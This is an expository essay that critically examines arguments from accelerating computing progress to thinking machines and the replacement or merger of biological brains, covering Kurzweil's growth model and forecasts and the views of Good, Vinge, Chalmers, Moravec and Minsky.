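# Arguments from accelerating technological progress to machine minds and the replacement of biological brains

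## The argument and the terms it uses

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that humans will ultimately "need to port our mental processes to a more suitable computational substrate." A substrate is the physical material in which a mind or a computation runs, such as neurons in a person or silicon in a present-day computer. Kurzweil reached this conclusion from charts of how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought over the twentieth century. Several other writers argue similarly. They start from the observation that technology improves at an accelerating rate, add claims about brains, minds and human motives, and conclude that thinking will move to machines, which will replace biological brains.

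Only the first part of such an argument extrapolates from a measured trend. The rest depends on neuroscience, the philosophy of mind and guesses about what people will want, which data on computing prices cannot settle. Someone who accepts the trend in full can therefore still reject the conclusion, and doubting the trend does not rule out expecting machines that think.

The idea is older than Kurzweil's charts. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in his memorial article *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's paraphrase, although Kurzweil prints them as a quotation from von Neumann, and they do not mention thinking machines. The statistician I. J. Good added those in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent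 Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before the year 2000. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future stop working. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

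### Five steps

The arguments in this family differ in detail, and some writers need only part of what follows. Laid out in full, the route from accelerating technology to the replacement of the brain has five steps:

1. Trend: technology improves at an accelerating rate, and this will carry computing far past the capacity of the human brain.
2. Speed: more computing and faster computing give faster and better thinking.
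3. Substrate: neurons cannot keep up, and other materials can do the work that neurons do.
4. Mind: what results is conscious, and it can be the same person as before.
5. Pressure: people will choose to replace their brains, or circumstances will force them to.

Kurzweil asserts some version of every step. Good assumes much less. His argument starts from a single machine that designs better than people do, and it would hold even if computing had improved slowly and irregularly until someone built that machine.

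The trend step depends on what "accelerating" means, and three kinds of growth are easy to confuse. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320. Hyperbolic growth can look unimpressive for a long time, as in 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, but the next entry in that series is infinite. Each number is 60 divided by the number of periods left, which starts at six and falls to zero. The first doubling (from 10 to 20) takes three periods, the second takes one and a half, the third takes three quarters, and infinitely many doublings fit into six periods.

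An exponential curve has a constant doubling time and a finite value at every date, and no date on it is special. Where it appears to turn sharply upward depends on the scale of the graph. Only the hyperbolic curve contains a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Kurzweil claims an intermediate kind of growth, which he calls double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This eventually exceeds any plain exponential but also stays finite, as Kurzweil acknowledges. For him, the rupture exists from the point of view of unaided humans, who can no longer follow what is going on.

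The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified at least three uses of the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it means any technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable. In the strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time, as in the "speed explosion" described by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, where faster machine designers take less and less time to build still faster ones. Chalmers noted that the laws of physics almost certainly forbid this. He uses the word in a moderate sense, for Good's chain of machines designing better machines, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity. This mostly helps the argument about brains, since machines don't need infinite speed or intelligence to surpass a human brain. However, a graph on which progress becomes a vertical line adds no support to the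 argument.

The speed step claims both that thinking will be faster and that it will be better, and these claims need separate support. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might spend the equivalent of a thousand years living as a dog without arriving at one human insight. He called superiority in speed alone "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ in more than speed. Kurzweil also allowed that hardware with the capacity of a brain is necessary but not sufficient, because the machine still needs the right organisation. He called this organisation the software of intelligence and hoped to get it largely by scanning brains and copying their design.

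The substrate step uses some terms from biology. A neuron is a nerve cell. When signals from other cells push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to synapses. These are the junctions where one neuron influences the next, most often by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which is one way brains learn. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. On those figures, each connection is very slow by the standard of electronics, and the brain's power comes from 100 trillion connections working in parallel.

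The claim that neurons are slow is separate from the claim that something else can do their work, which depends on what that work is. If all that matters about a neuron is which spikes come in and which go out, a fast enough circuit could in principle replace it. If the chemistry inside the cell matters too, the circuit has much more to reproduce. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 where this uncertainty led to very different estimates. Most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. Vinge calculated that, if the minority were right, the hardware of the day might have been as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, though Vinge hinted that this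 was unsurprising because they had come to discuss "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

The mind step concerns consciousness as well as performance. A being is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that being. Chalmers divides the relevant theories into functionalist and biological ones. Functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, meaning how a system's parts affect one another, so a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theories hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no nonbiological system can have it. Chalmers places himself and Daniel Dennett on the functionalist side and describes John Searle and Ned Block as sympathetic to the biological view.

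A biological theorist can accept the substrate step, agreeing that a silicon replica would do everything a brain does and even insist that it is conscious, and still deny that it feels anything. Even a conscious replica might not be the person it copies. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who would have the same conscious states as him but would still be somebody else. The claim that a person survives the move to a machine therefore needs its own argument.

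That leaves pressure. Kurzweil argued from economics that a slightly more intelligent product sells better than its predecessor, that companies that fall behind go out of business, and that stopping the process would require repealing capitalism. Vinge argued from competition more broadly. He thought that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws such advances merely ensures that someone else gets them first. These are reasons to expect people to keep building better machines, but not yet to expect them to replace their own brains. A firm may have to buy better software or fail, but it doesn't follow that its employees have to exchange their neurons for something faster. To show that people will replace their brains, one would have to show that those who don't stand to lose something they are unwilling to lose, or that others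 will leave them no choice.

### Three conclusions

Writers on this subject often move between three conclusions without saying so: that machines will think, that machines will do most of the thinking, and, most radically, that biological brains will disappear. Each requires quite different evidence.

Whether machines will think depends partly on what counts as thinking. In his case for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life. Someone who uses this definition doesn't need to show that machines would be conscious, but someone who means conscious thought does.

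The claim that machines will do most of the thinking is about their share of the total, so it can come true without any change in human brains. Suppose that all human brains together continue to do one unit of thinking, while machines start at one unit and double ten times. Machines then do 1,024 of the 1,025 units, or 99.9 percent, although every brain is still working as before. Kurzweil argues in this way that nonbiological thinking must come to dominate, because it is growing while biological thinking is, for all practical purposes, at a standstill.

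Kurzweil wrote that the dominance of nonbiological intelligence "does not imply the end of biological intelligence". He expected some people to remain unenhanced, with far more capable machines using only a trivial part of their power to serve those people's needs. He also expected biological brains with vast artificial extensions to exist alongside fully nonbiological ones. These expectations are hard to reconcile with the remark that "we" will need to port our mental processes, unless "we" means many people rather than everyone. His essay is a good source for the claim that machines will do most of the thinking, but not for the claim that biological brains will vanish.

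Biological brains could also disappear without anyone's mind being transferred to a machine. Chalmers saw four possible places for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction would eliminate biological brains, as integration might, but without preserving anyone's mind. Isolated or inferior humans would presumably keep the brains they have. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) complained that popular discussion of the singularity confuses two very different outcomes, one in which the superintelligence belongs to machines and another in which it belongs to posthumans, the descendants of people who merged with their technology. He found that careful accounts of either outcome share three elements (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence), and he thought the confusion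 had helped to discredit the whole debate.

### Forecasts, conditionals and value judgements

Some conclusions in these arguments are forecasts, and others are conditionals. "Thinking on nonbiological substrates will dominate before 2100" is a forecast, which events will confirm or refute. Chalmers stated a conditional when he wrote that people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely "if we are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems". This could be true even if nobody ever wants to match them, so it does not predict what people will do. Testing it would mean comparing what brains and machines can do, and asking whether a partly biological system could match a nonbiological one.

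Other claims are judgements about whether the outcome would be good. Kurzweil called the Singularity "the goal of our civilization" and the freeing of the mind from its physical limits the necessary next step in evolution. He added that his projections come from the dynamics of technological growth, not from such ideas. Taking him at his word, one can assess the projections separately. Nor is something desirable just because it is going to happen. Vinge thought that the Singularity will happen if it can, but also that the era after it could be "pretty bad", and that the human race might become physically extinct.

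Kurzweil's sentence about porting our mental processes can be read in three ways, because of the word "need". It might mean that the move will happen, that it is necessary for something people want, or that they ought to make it. In the next sentence of his essay, he explains that our minds will then no longer "have to stay so small", which suggests the second reading. The need is then relative to the aim of having a larger mind, and a person content with a mind of the present size has, so far, no reason to move.

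## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns to merger with machines

Kurzweil's argument begins with evolution and treats the history of life and the history of technology as one continuous process. Cells came first, followed by DNA, which recorded the designs that had worked. Billions of years later, a species with abstract thought and an opposable thumb began to make tools, and used those tools to make better ones. Because the products of each stage help to create the next, each stage takes less time than the one before. Kurzweil claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve at an exponentially growing pace, and calls this the law of accelerating returns.

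He adds investment as a second source of acceleration. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. He thinks the next stage in this history will be a shift from biological thinking to a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking, in which the nonbiological part will come to dominate.

### From one technology to the next

One objection is that exponential growth runs out. When a species reaches a new habitat, as rabbits did in Australia, it multiplies exponentially until it runs short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts that something similar happens to every particular technology. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the method approaches its limits. However, as one method nears its limits, another tends to replace it and begin its own S-curve, and a series of these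 curves can make up one long exponential.

His main evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found five generations of hardware:

1. electromechanical calculators, like those in the 1890 United States census
2. machines built from relays (electrically operated switches)
3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
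4. computers with separate transistors, which served in the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth generation. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 at the latest. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would then take over, so the limit on shrinking transistors does not refute him. On his chart, growth also sped up from one generation to the next. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

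Four successful handovers don't guarantee a fifth, but Kurzweil expects more. He thinks technology depends on the tools left by earlier stages, which keep improving, and on human ingenuity in changing markets, which keeps producing new options, rather than on a fixed supply of a resource such as food. He accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

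Kurzweil also argues that people who ignore exponential growth make predictable mistakes. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls the biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant pace, the job would have taken ten thousand years. But if the amount sequenced doubles every year, it passes 80 percent after thirteen years and reaches 100 percent during the fourteenth. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

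### The growth model

Kurzweil also turned the law into a small mathematical model of computing. V is the power of computation, measured as price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The model is easiest to follow in the notation of *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, where it starts from two assumptions:

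V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

The first equation means that twice as much knowledge gives twice as much computing per dollar. In the second, dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and this is proportional to the computing power available, because better computers help people to design the next ones. The constants c1 and c2 set the scale. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W

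so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size, like money earning compound interest. The solution is W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t), where W0 is the starting amount, e is about 2.718 and ^ means "to the power of". This is plain exponential growth. V is proportional to W, so it grows in the same way, with a constant doubling time.

But Kurzweil's data had shrinking doubling times. To account for them, he added N, the amount of money spent on computation, which he assumed to grow exponentially as N = c3 × e^(c4 × t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both the power of each machine and the amount spent on machines:

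dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1 × c2 × N × W

The percentage growth rate of W is no longer constant. It is proportional to N, so it grows exponentially too. The solution is

W = A × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t))

where A is a constant and exp(x) is another way to write e^x. This is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another.

Kurzweil printed a different formula in 2001, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), and mistakenly called it a double exponential. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its growth rate therefore rises by the same amount in each period instead of being multiplied by the same factor. With the simplest constants, 2^(t²) and the double exponential 2^(2^t) both equal 65,536 when t is 4, but when t is 6, the first is about 69 billion and the second is about 18 billion billion.

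This mistake does not damage the argument. The equations in the 2001 essay do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data, and the 2005 appendix contains the right solution.

A more serious problem is that the model and the fitted curve together imply too little growth in spending. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to N, the spending on computation. On the fitted curve, that growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so spending should have risen only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. Yet Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to yearly revenue of more than a trillion dollars by 2005. If extra spending had sped up progress as much as he assumes, progress would have accelerated far more than he found. A defender could plausibly answer that each extra dollar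 buys less progress than the last, but this would mean abandoning the model's assumption that the growth rate is proportional to spending.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each added unit of knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V) instead of adding to it, so V = exp(W). If a constant number of people then add knowledge at a steady pace, without any help from computers, V grows exponentially. An ordinary Moore's law can therefore arise without the feedback loop at the centre of Kurzweil's theory, so an exponential trend in the data is not evidence that the loop exists. If computers instead produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, V grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a definite date.

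Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and calls this conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. In the appendix, he considers equations that become infinite at a definite date, but rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential. Small changes in the assumptions produce exponential, double exponential or hyperbolic growth, so the forecasts depend mainly on the fitted curve and on whether it continues.

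### From computing power to dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity so that he could derive dates from the curve. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The total for ten billion people is 2 × 10^26.

The fitted curve for the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys is

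10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900, the power of 3.4 equals 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. That is one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or slightly less than one a day. In 2000, the exponent is 9.4, which is about 2.5 billion calculations a second. Kurzweil derived four dates by extending the curve, and they check out:

| Milestone | Calculations per second needed per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Doubling time on the curve by then |
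|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 11 months |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037 | 9 months |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 | 8 months |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059 | 7 months |

Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward also assume that most computing would come to consist of the simple operations found in neural networks, and that special hardware could do these at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary calculations. By his own reckoning, this makes the predicted dates about six years earlier.

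Large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power make little difference to this kind of forecast, which is its great strength. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons perform quantum computations, which would make each neuron far more powerful than Kurzweil assumed. Kurzweil doubted it, but replied that even if neurons were a thousand times more complex than he thought, the date would slip by only about 9 years. A factor of a million would delay it by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by about 24. Calculating from his curve gives nearly the same delays, but they are this short only because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at sixteen months, a factor of a billion would delay the date by about 40 years.

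The essay's best-known number comes from a separate claim. Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But the rate would rise during each decade, and adding it up continuously gives about 14,800 years. Kurzweil seems to have used the first method. In a 2005 talk summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, he gave 10,000 years of change for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100, which matches the decade-by-decade sums.

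The claim that a century will contain 20,000 years of progress doesn't follow from the computing curve. This matters more than the difference between 14,800 and 20,000, which is minor in an argument about enormous change. The "rate of progress" that is said to double every decade is the rate at which new methods replace old ones across all technology. The growth rate on the computing curve takes about 57 years to double. Accurate data on computer prices therefore cannot confirm the claim, or even be used to define a year of progress.

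### Why the brain falls behind

Kurzweil gives three main reasons why biological brains will not keep their lead.

The first is speed. Kurzweil estimated that electronic circuits are about ten million times faster than the brain's connections. In 2005 he added that signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the brain but can approach the speed of light in a machine, which is at least three million times faster. These figures do not show whether faster parts produce faster or better thought. The estimate of 2 × 10^16 also already includes the brain's slowness, so anyone who counts it again as a separate handicap needs to explain why parallel work cannot make up for slow steps.

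The second reason is that the brain's capacity is fixed, because a skull has room for only so many connections. According to Kurzweil, evolution gave the most advanced mammals about one cubic inch of extra brain every hundred thousand years, while computers were doubling in capacity roughly every year. He allows for small gains from genetic engineering, but expects the combined capacity of all biological brains to stay at about 10^26 calculations per second. The combined capacity of machines was still millions of times smaller in 2001, and he expected it to exceed that of brains before 2030.

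The third reason is that people cannot copy knowledge from one brain to another. Someone who has learned French cannot transfer it to a friend, who has to study it from the beginning. Kurzweil's company spent years training a research computer to recognise continuous speech, and afterwards anyone could load the trained patterns onto another computer in seconds. Once one machine had learned a skill, all the others could copy it. This advantage would remain even if machines never became faster or larger than brains.

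These points make a good case that machines will have large advantages over unaided brains once they can do what brains do, but they don't show how machines will get that far. Kurzweil proposed copying the brain's design, and argued that this is less daunting than it sounds. The genome specifies the brain's initial design and contains only about 100 million bytes once its redundancies are removed, while a full record of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. He argued that researchers could therefore work out the principles of each region without copying every connection, and cited Lloyd Watts's software model of part of the human auditory system as an early success.

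Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve exponentially too, and knowledge of the brain to follow close behind. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the 2005 book's argument, points out that he argues understanding of the brain will grow fast but never compares its growth with that of hardware or measures it in years. Understanding may not double every year even if scanner resolution does, and nobody knows how many doublings of understanding would be needed.

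### How the merger would work

Kurzweil expected the merger to come through nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which he thought would be feasible by about 2030. People would swallow or inject billions of them, and they would travel through the capillaries to every part of the brain. There they would detect when nearby neurons fire, and could also trigger or prevent firing. They would communicate with one another wirelessly, so a pair of nanobots could connect two neurons that have no biological link. The nanobots could also link the brain to nonbiological circuits outside it.

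Kurzweil cited "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute as evidence that electronics and neurons can communicate. The devices could both detect a neuron's firing and trigger it, and the researchers had used them to control the movements of a living leech. He believed that the remaining obstacles were the devices' size and cost, and that both were falling exponentially. He preferred nanobots to surgical implants because they could reach billions of places at once instead of a few, and because a person could order them all to leave.

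In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that once the brain contained some machine intelligence, the machine part would at least double in power every year, while the biological part would stay the same. If the machine part started with a millionth of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would reach that capacity after twenty years and a thousand times that capacity after thirty.

This is probably the most persuasive part of the scenario, because people would never have to decide to give up their brains, only to accept a series of useful, reversible improvements. But it assumes that the biological and nonbiological parts would work together as one mind. A person with a very powerful computer attached might instead be like someone with slow access to an excellent adviser, and making the adviser more capable would not by itself expand the person's own mind.

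A second route is to scan someone's brain and use the scan to make a copy in a computer. Kurzweil expected highly detailed maps of the brain to make this possible by the third decade of the century. He was less sure what it would achieve for the person scanned, and in the essay he questions whether a "new Ray" would really be the old one. He expected no clear distinction between human and machine by the second half of the century.

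Neither route gets rid of biological brains. In 2005 Kurzweil repeated that biological intelligence need not end, and this time he gave a reason. The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation with a woman named Molly, who worries that if she stays biological, she will use up matter and energy that machines could use far more efficiently. Kurzweil's character replies that the biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so keeping it would leave almost all of both for machines. This shows that a civilisation of machines could preserve biological people while giving up very little, but not that it would choose to. Molly points out that humans have not done very well at preserving the rain forest.

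### Later versions

The main change in 2005 was that Kurzweil gave a date for the Singularity, 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation. He assumed that by the early 2030s the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation, and that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. Each year's new hardware would then provide 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains. He did not think this would expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26, and each year's new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains, which he thought would be enough.

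AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why a factor of a billion should cause a profound disruption when a factor of one would not. The 2045 date is also slightly earlier than the book's own appendix implies, since 1,000 dollars buys 10^26 calculations per second there only around 2049, though a few years hardly matter on this scale. Even if the hardware trend holds exactly, the date depends on Kurzweil's judgement about how much computing power it would take to transform society.

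Kurzweil's other famous date is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test. To pass, the machine must exchange text messages with a judge who is also messaging people and cannot tell which is which. He first gave this date, the older of the two, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and has kept it since.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power has changed much more than his dates. In 2005 he halved it to 10^16 calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each region does, and gave 10^19 for one that includes the details of every neuron and connection. By 2024 he had reduced his main estimate to 10^14, one two-hundredth of the 2001 figure. The reduction affects whether the first forecast in the table came true. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of his 2024 book, he put the best price-performance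 at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is five times his new estimate for the brain and a fortieth of his original one.

Kurzweil's claim about the trend also became weaker. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. His new chart shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that his line curved upward, and his formula from that year would have given a gain of roughly 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The longer record in the 2024 summary also shows little acceleration. He counted a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939, an average of one doubling every eighteen months, which is not much slower than the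 recent pace. He still uses the name "law of accelerating returns", but now describes it as computing getting exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier.

Kurzweil now places part of the merger outside the skull. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to the internet, where "virtual neurons" in data centres would add further layers. He expects the nonbiological part of the mind to provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological part at first, and millions of times more by 2045. He therefore sees AI as becoming part of people rather than competing with them.

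Reports from 2026 show no change in Kurzweil's dates. In September, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), on the Hungarian news site ma.hu, reported that he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, although most of its material came from the 2024 book. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him on merging with AI and described him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, but his remarks there mention neither implants nor dates. He said that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done" and is "a way of us expanding who we are". If that counts as merging, the merger has begun without changing anyone's brain and could continue without anyone replacing theirs.

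## The view that machines will succeed humans: Moravec, Minsky and Sutton

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, whereas Hans Moravec expected machines that could carry on by themselves. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a "postbiological" future in which "the tide of cultural change" has carried off the human race. Its successors would be robots that people had built, and he thought of them as humanity's children. Two other AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Richard Sutton, have defended versions of the same view. All three think that intelligence will outgrow biological people and that this is mostly good. Their reasons differ, and some depend much more than others on accelerating progress.

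### Culture without genes

In *After Life* (1989), an essay he adapted from the book, Moravec argues that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture changes much faster. He describes human DNA as a tape of about a billion bits that evolution has compiled over at least three billion years. Nervous systems that can learn made adaptation faster, because an animal can try out a new behaviour without growing a new body. Language then let people pass on what they had learned, and printing and computers sped this up.

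So far culture has needed people, since books and machines can't maintain themselves. Moravec thinks this will change once robots can do all the physical and mental work that keeps a culture going, including building and improving robots. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next "without us, and without the genes that built us". He called this a genetic takeover. According to *Memetic Takeover*, an online essay on cultural evolution, the term comes from a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that the Earth had already seen several such takeovers.

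This argument requires that culture change faster than genes, which it plainly does, and that machines become capable enough to sustain culture. It doesn't require the pace of change to keep rising. But it shows at most that culture could continue without people. Moravec wrote that our DNA will find itself "out of a job", but humans could survive even if culture no longer needed them. To conclude that machines will displace humans, he also needs the premise that the two will compete, which he assumes when he writes that DNA will have lost an "evolutionary race".

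Moravec didn't think biology could keep up with machines. Genetic engineers might design better humans, but these would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and would still think with neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He concluded that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". People could take part in the new world by moving their minds into machines, which he pictured as a surgical procedure, but he didn't expect them to stay the people they had been. Minds in machines could copy and merge memories. Since someone else would always have better skills to borrow, each mind would end up remembering mostly other people's experiences, so even for those who joined, this future would preserve culture better than individuals.

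### From the retina to the whole brain

To say when machines would be ready, Moravec had to estimate how much computing the brain does. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and programmers had already written software that did similar work for robots. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) has three steps:

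1. The retina sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million reports a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such report. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
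3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the least certain. In *After Life*, Moravec had noted that the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times as many neurons, and he had compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. The rest of the calculation stayed the same, so the tenfold increase in his estimate by 1998 came entirely from the choice of factor.

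Both figures are far below Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which counted the activity of every connection in the brain. Moravec's 1998 figure is 200 times lower because he counted the work an efficient program would need to do to get the same results. His figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He admitted this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second, but he assumed a program could imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

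Arithmetic shows how large such savings can be. A person doing long multiplication uses a great many neurons and may take minutes, while a computer needs only a few instructions. We can only guess whether the rest of thought can be compressed in the same way, and studying the retina can't settle it. Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate to Moravec's number, 10^14.

Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina is typical of brain tissue. The retina is flat and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. Sandberg made his own estimate from groups of cortical neurons called columns. He assumed about 10^14 links between columns, each carrying about 100 spikes a second, and got 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times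 Moravec's figure. He also argued that scaling by the number of neurons would make Moravec's estimate ten to a hundred times higher, but the neuron ratio he gave, between 1,000 and 10,000, would lower it by the same factor.

Moravec argued that volume is a better guide to the brain's computing power than the number of neurons. Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, so he expected it to maximise computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too low or too high. But he rejected counting spikes, because he thought the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it."

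Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought this was consistent with his estimate because Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and if the true figure for the brain were ten times higher, the same argument could be made by assuming that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

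Moravec's prediction that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 has done well. By the price-performance figure in Kurzweil's 2024 summary, 1,000 dollars already bought about five times that much computing power, if his "calculations" are comparable to Moravec's instructions.

Moravec also expected the abilities of AI to keep pace with its hardware. He blamed the field's slow start on weak hardware, since typical AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. After that, the power available to them doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. Hanson asked whether it would then make sense to fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary machines would have human-level hardware in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14 on the same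 budget. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to make use of it. This concedes a good deal to Hanson, because it means that hardware determines only the earliest possible date for human-level AI.

### Minsky on replacing the brain

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, started from the common desire for longer lives and better minds. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he argued that both will eventually require people to replace their brains, and he cited no trend in computing prices.

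Minsky pointed out that the average human lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. He didn't think curing diseases one by one would raise the maximum, because bodies also wear out. Cells constantly make random chemical mistakes, and the body can't check itself for them because it has no record of which cells belong where. Computers can check their programs against stored copies. Minsky thought evolution couldn't produce a similar system in animals, because correcting every error would also stop mutation, and their descendants couldn't adapt.

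That leaves replacing the parts that fail. This works for a heart, which is a pump, but a patient who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge that made her who she was. Minsky proposed building a new brain that does what the old one did. Engineers would use nanotechnology, which he described as placing each atom and molecule exactly where they want it. He thought the copy would have to reproduce only each part's important effects on the other parts.

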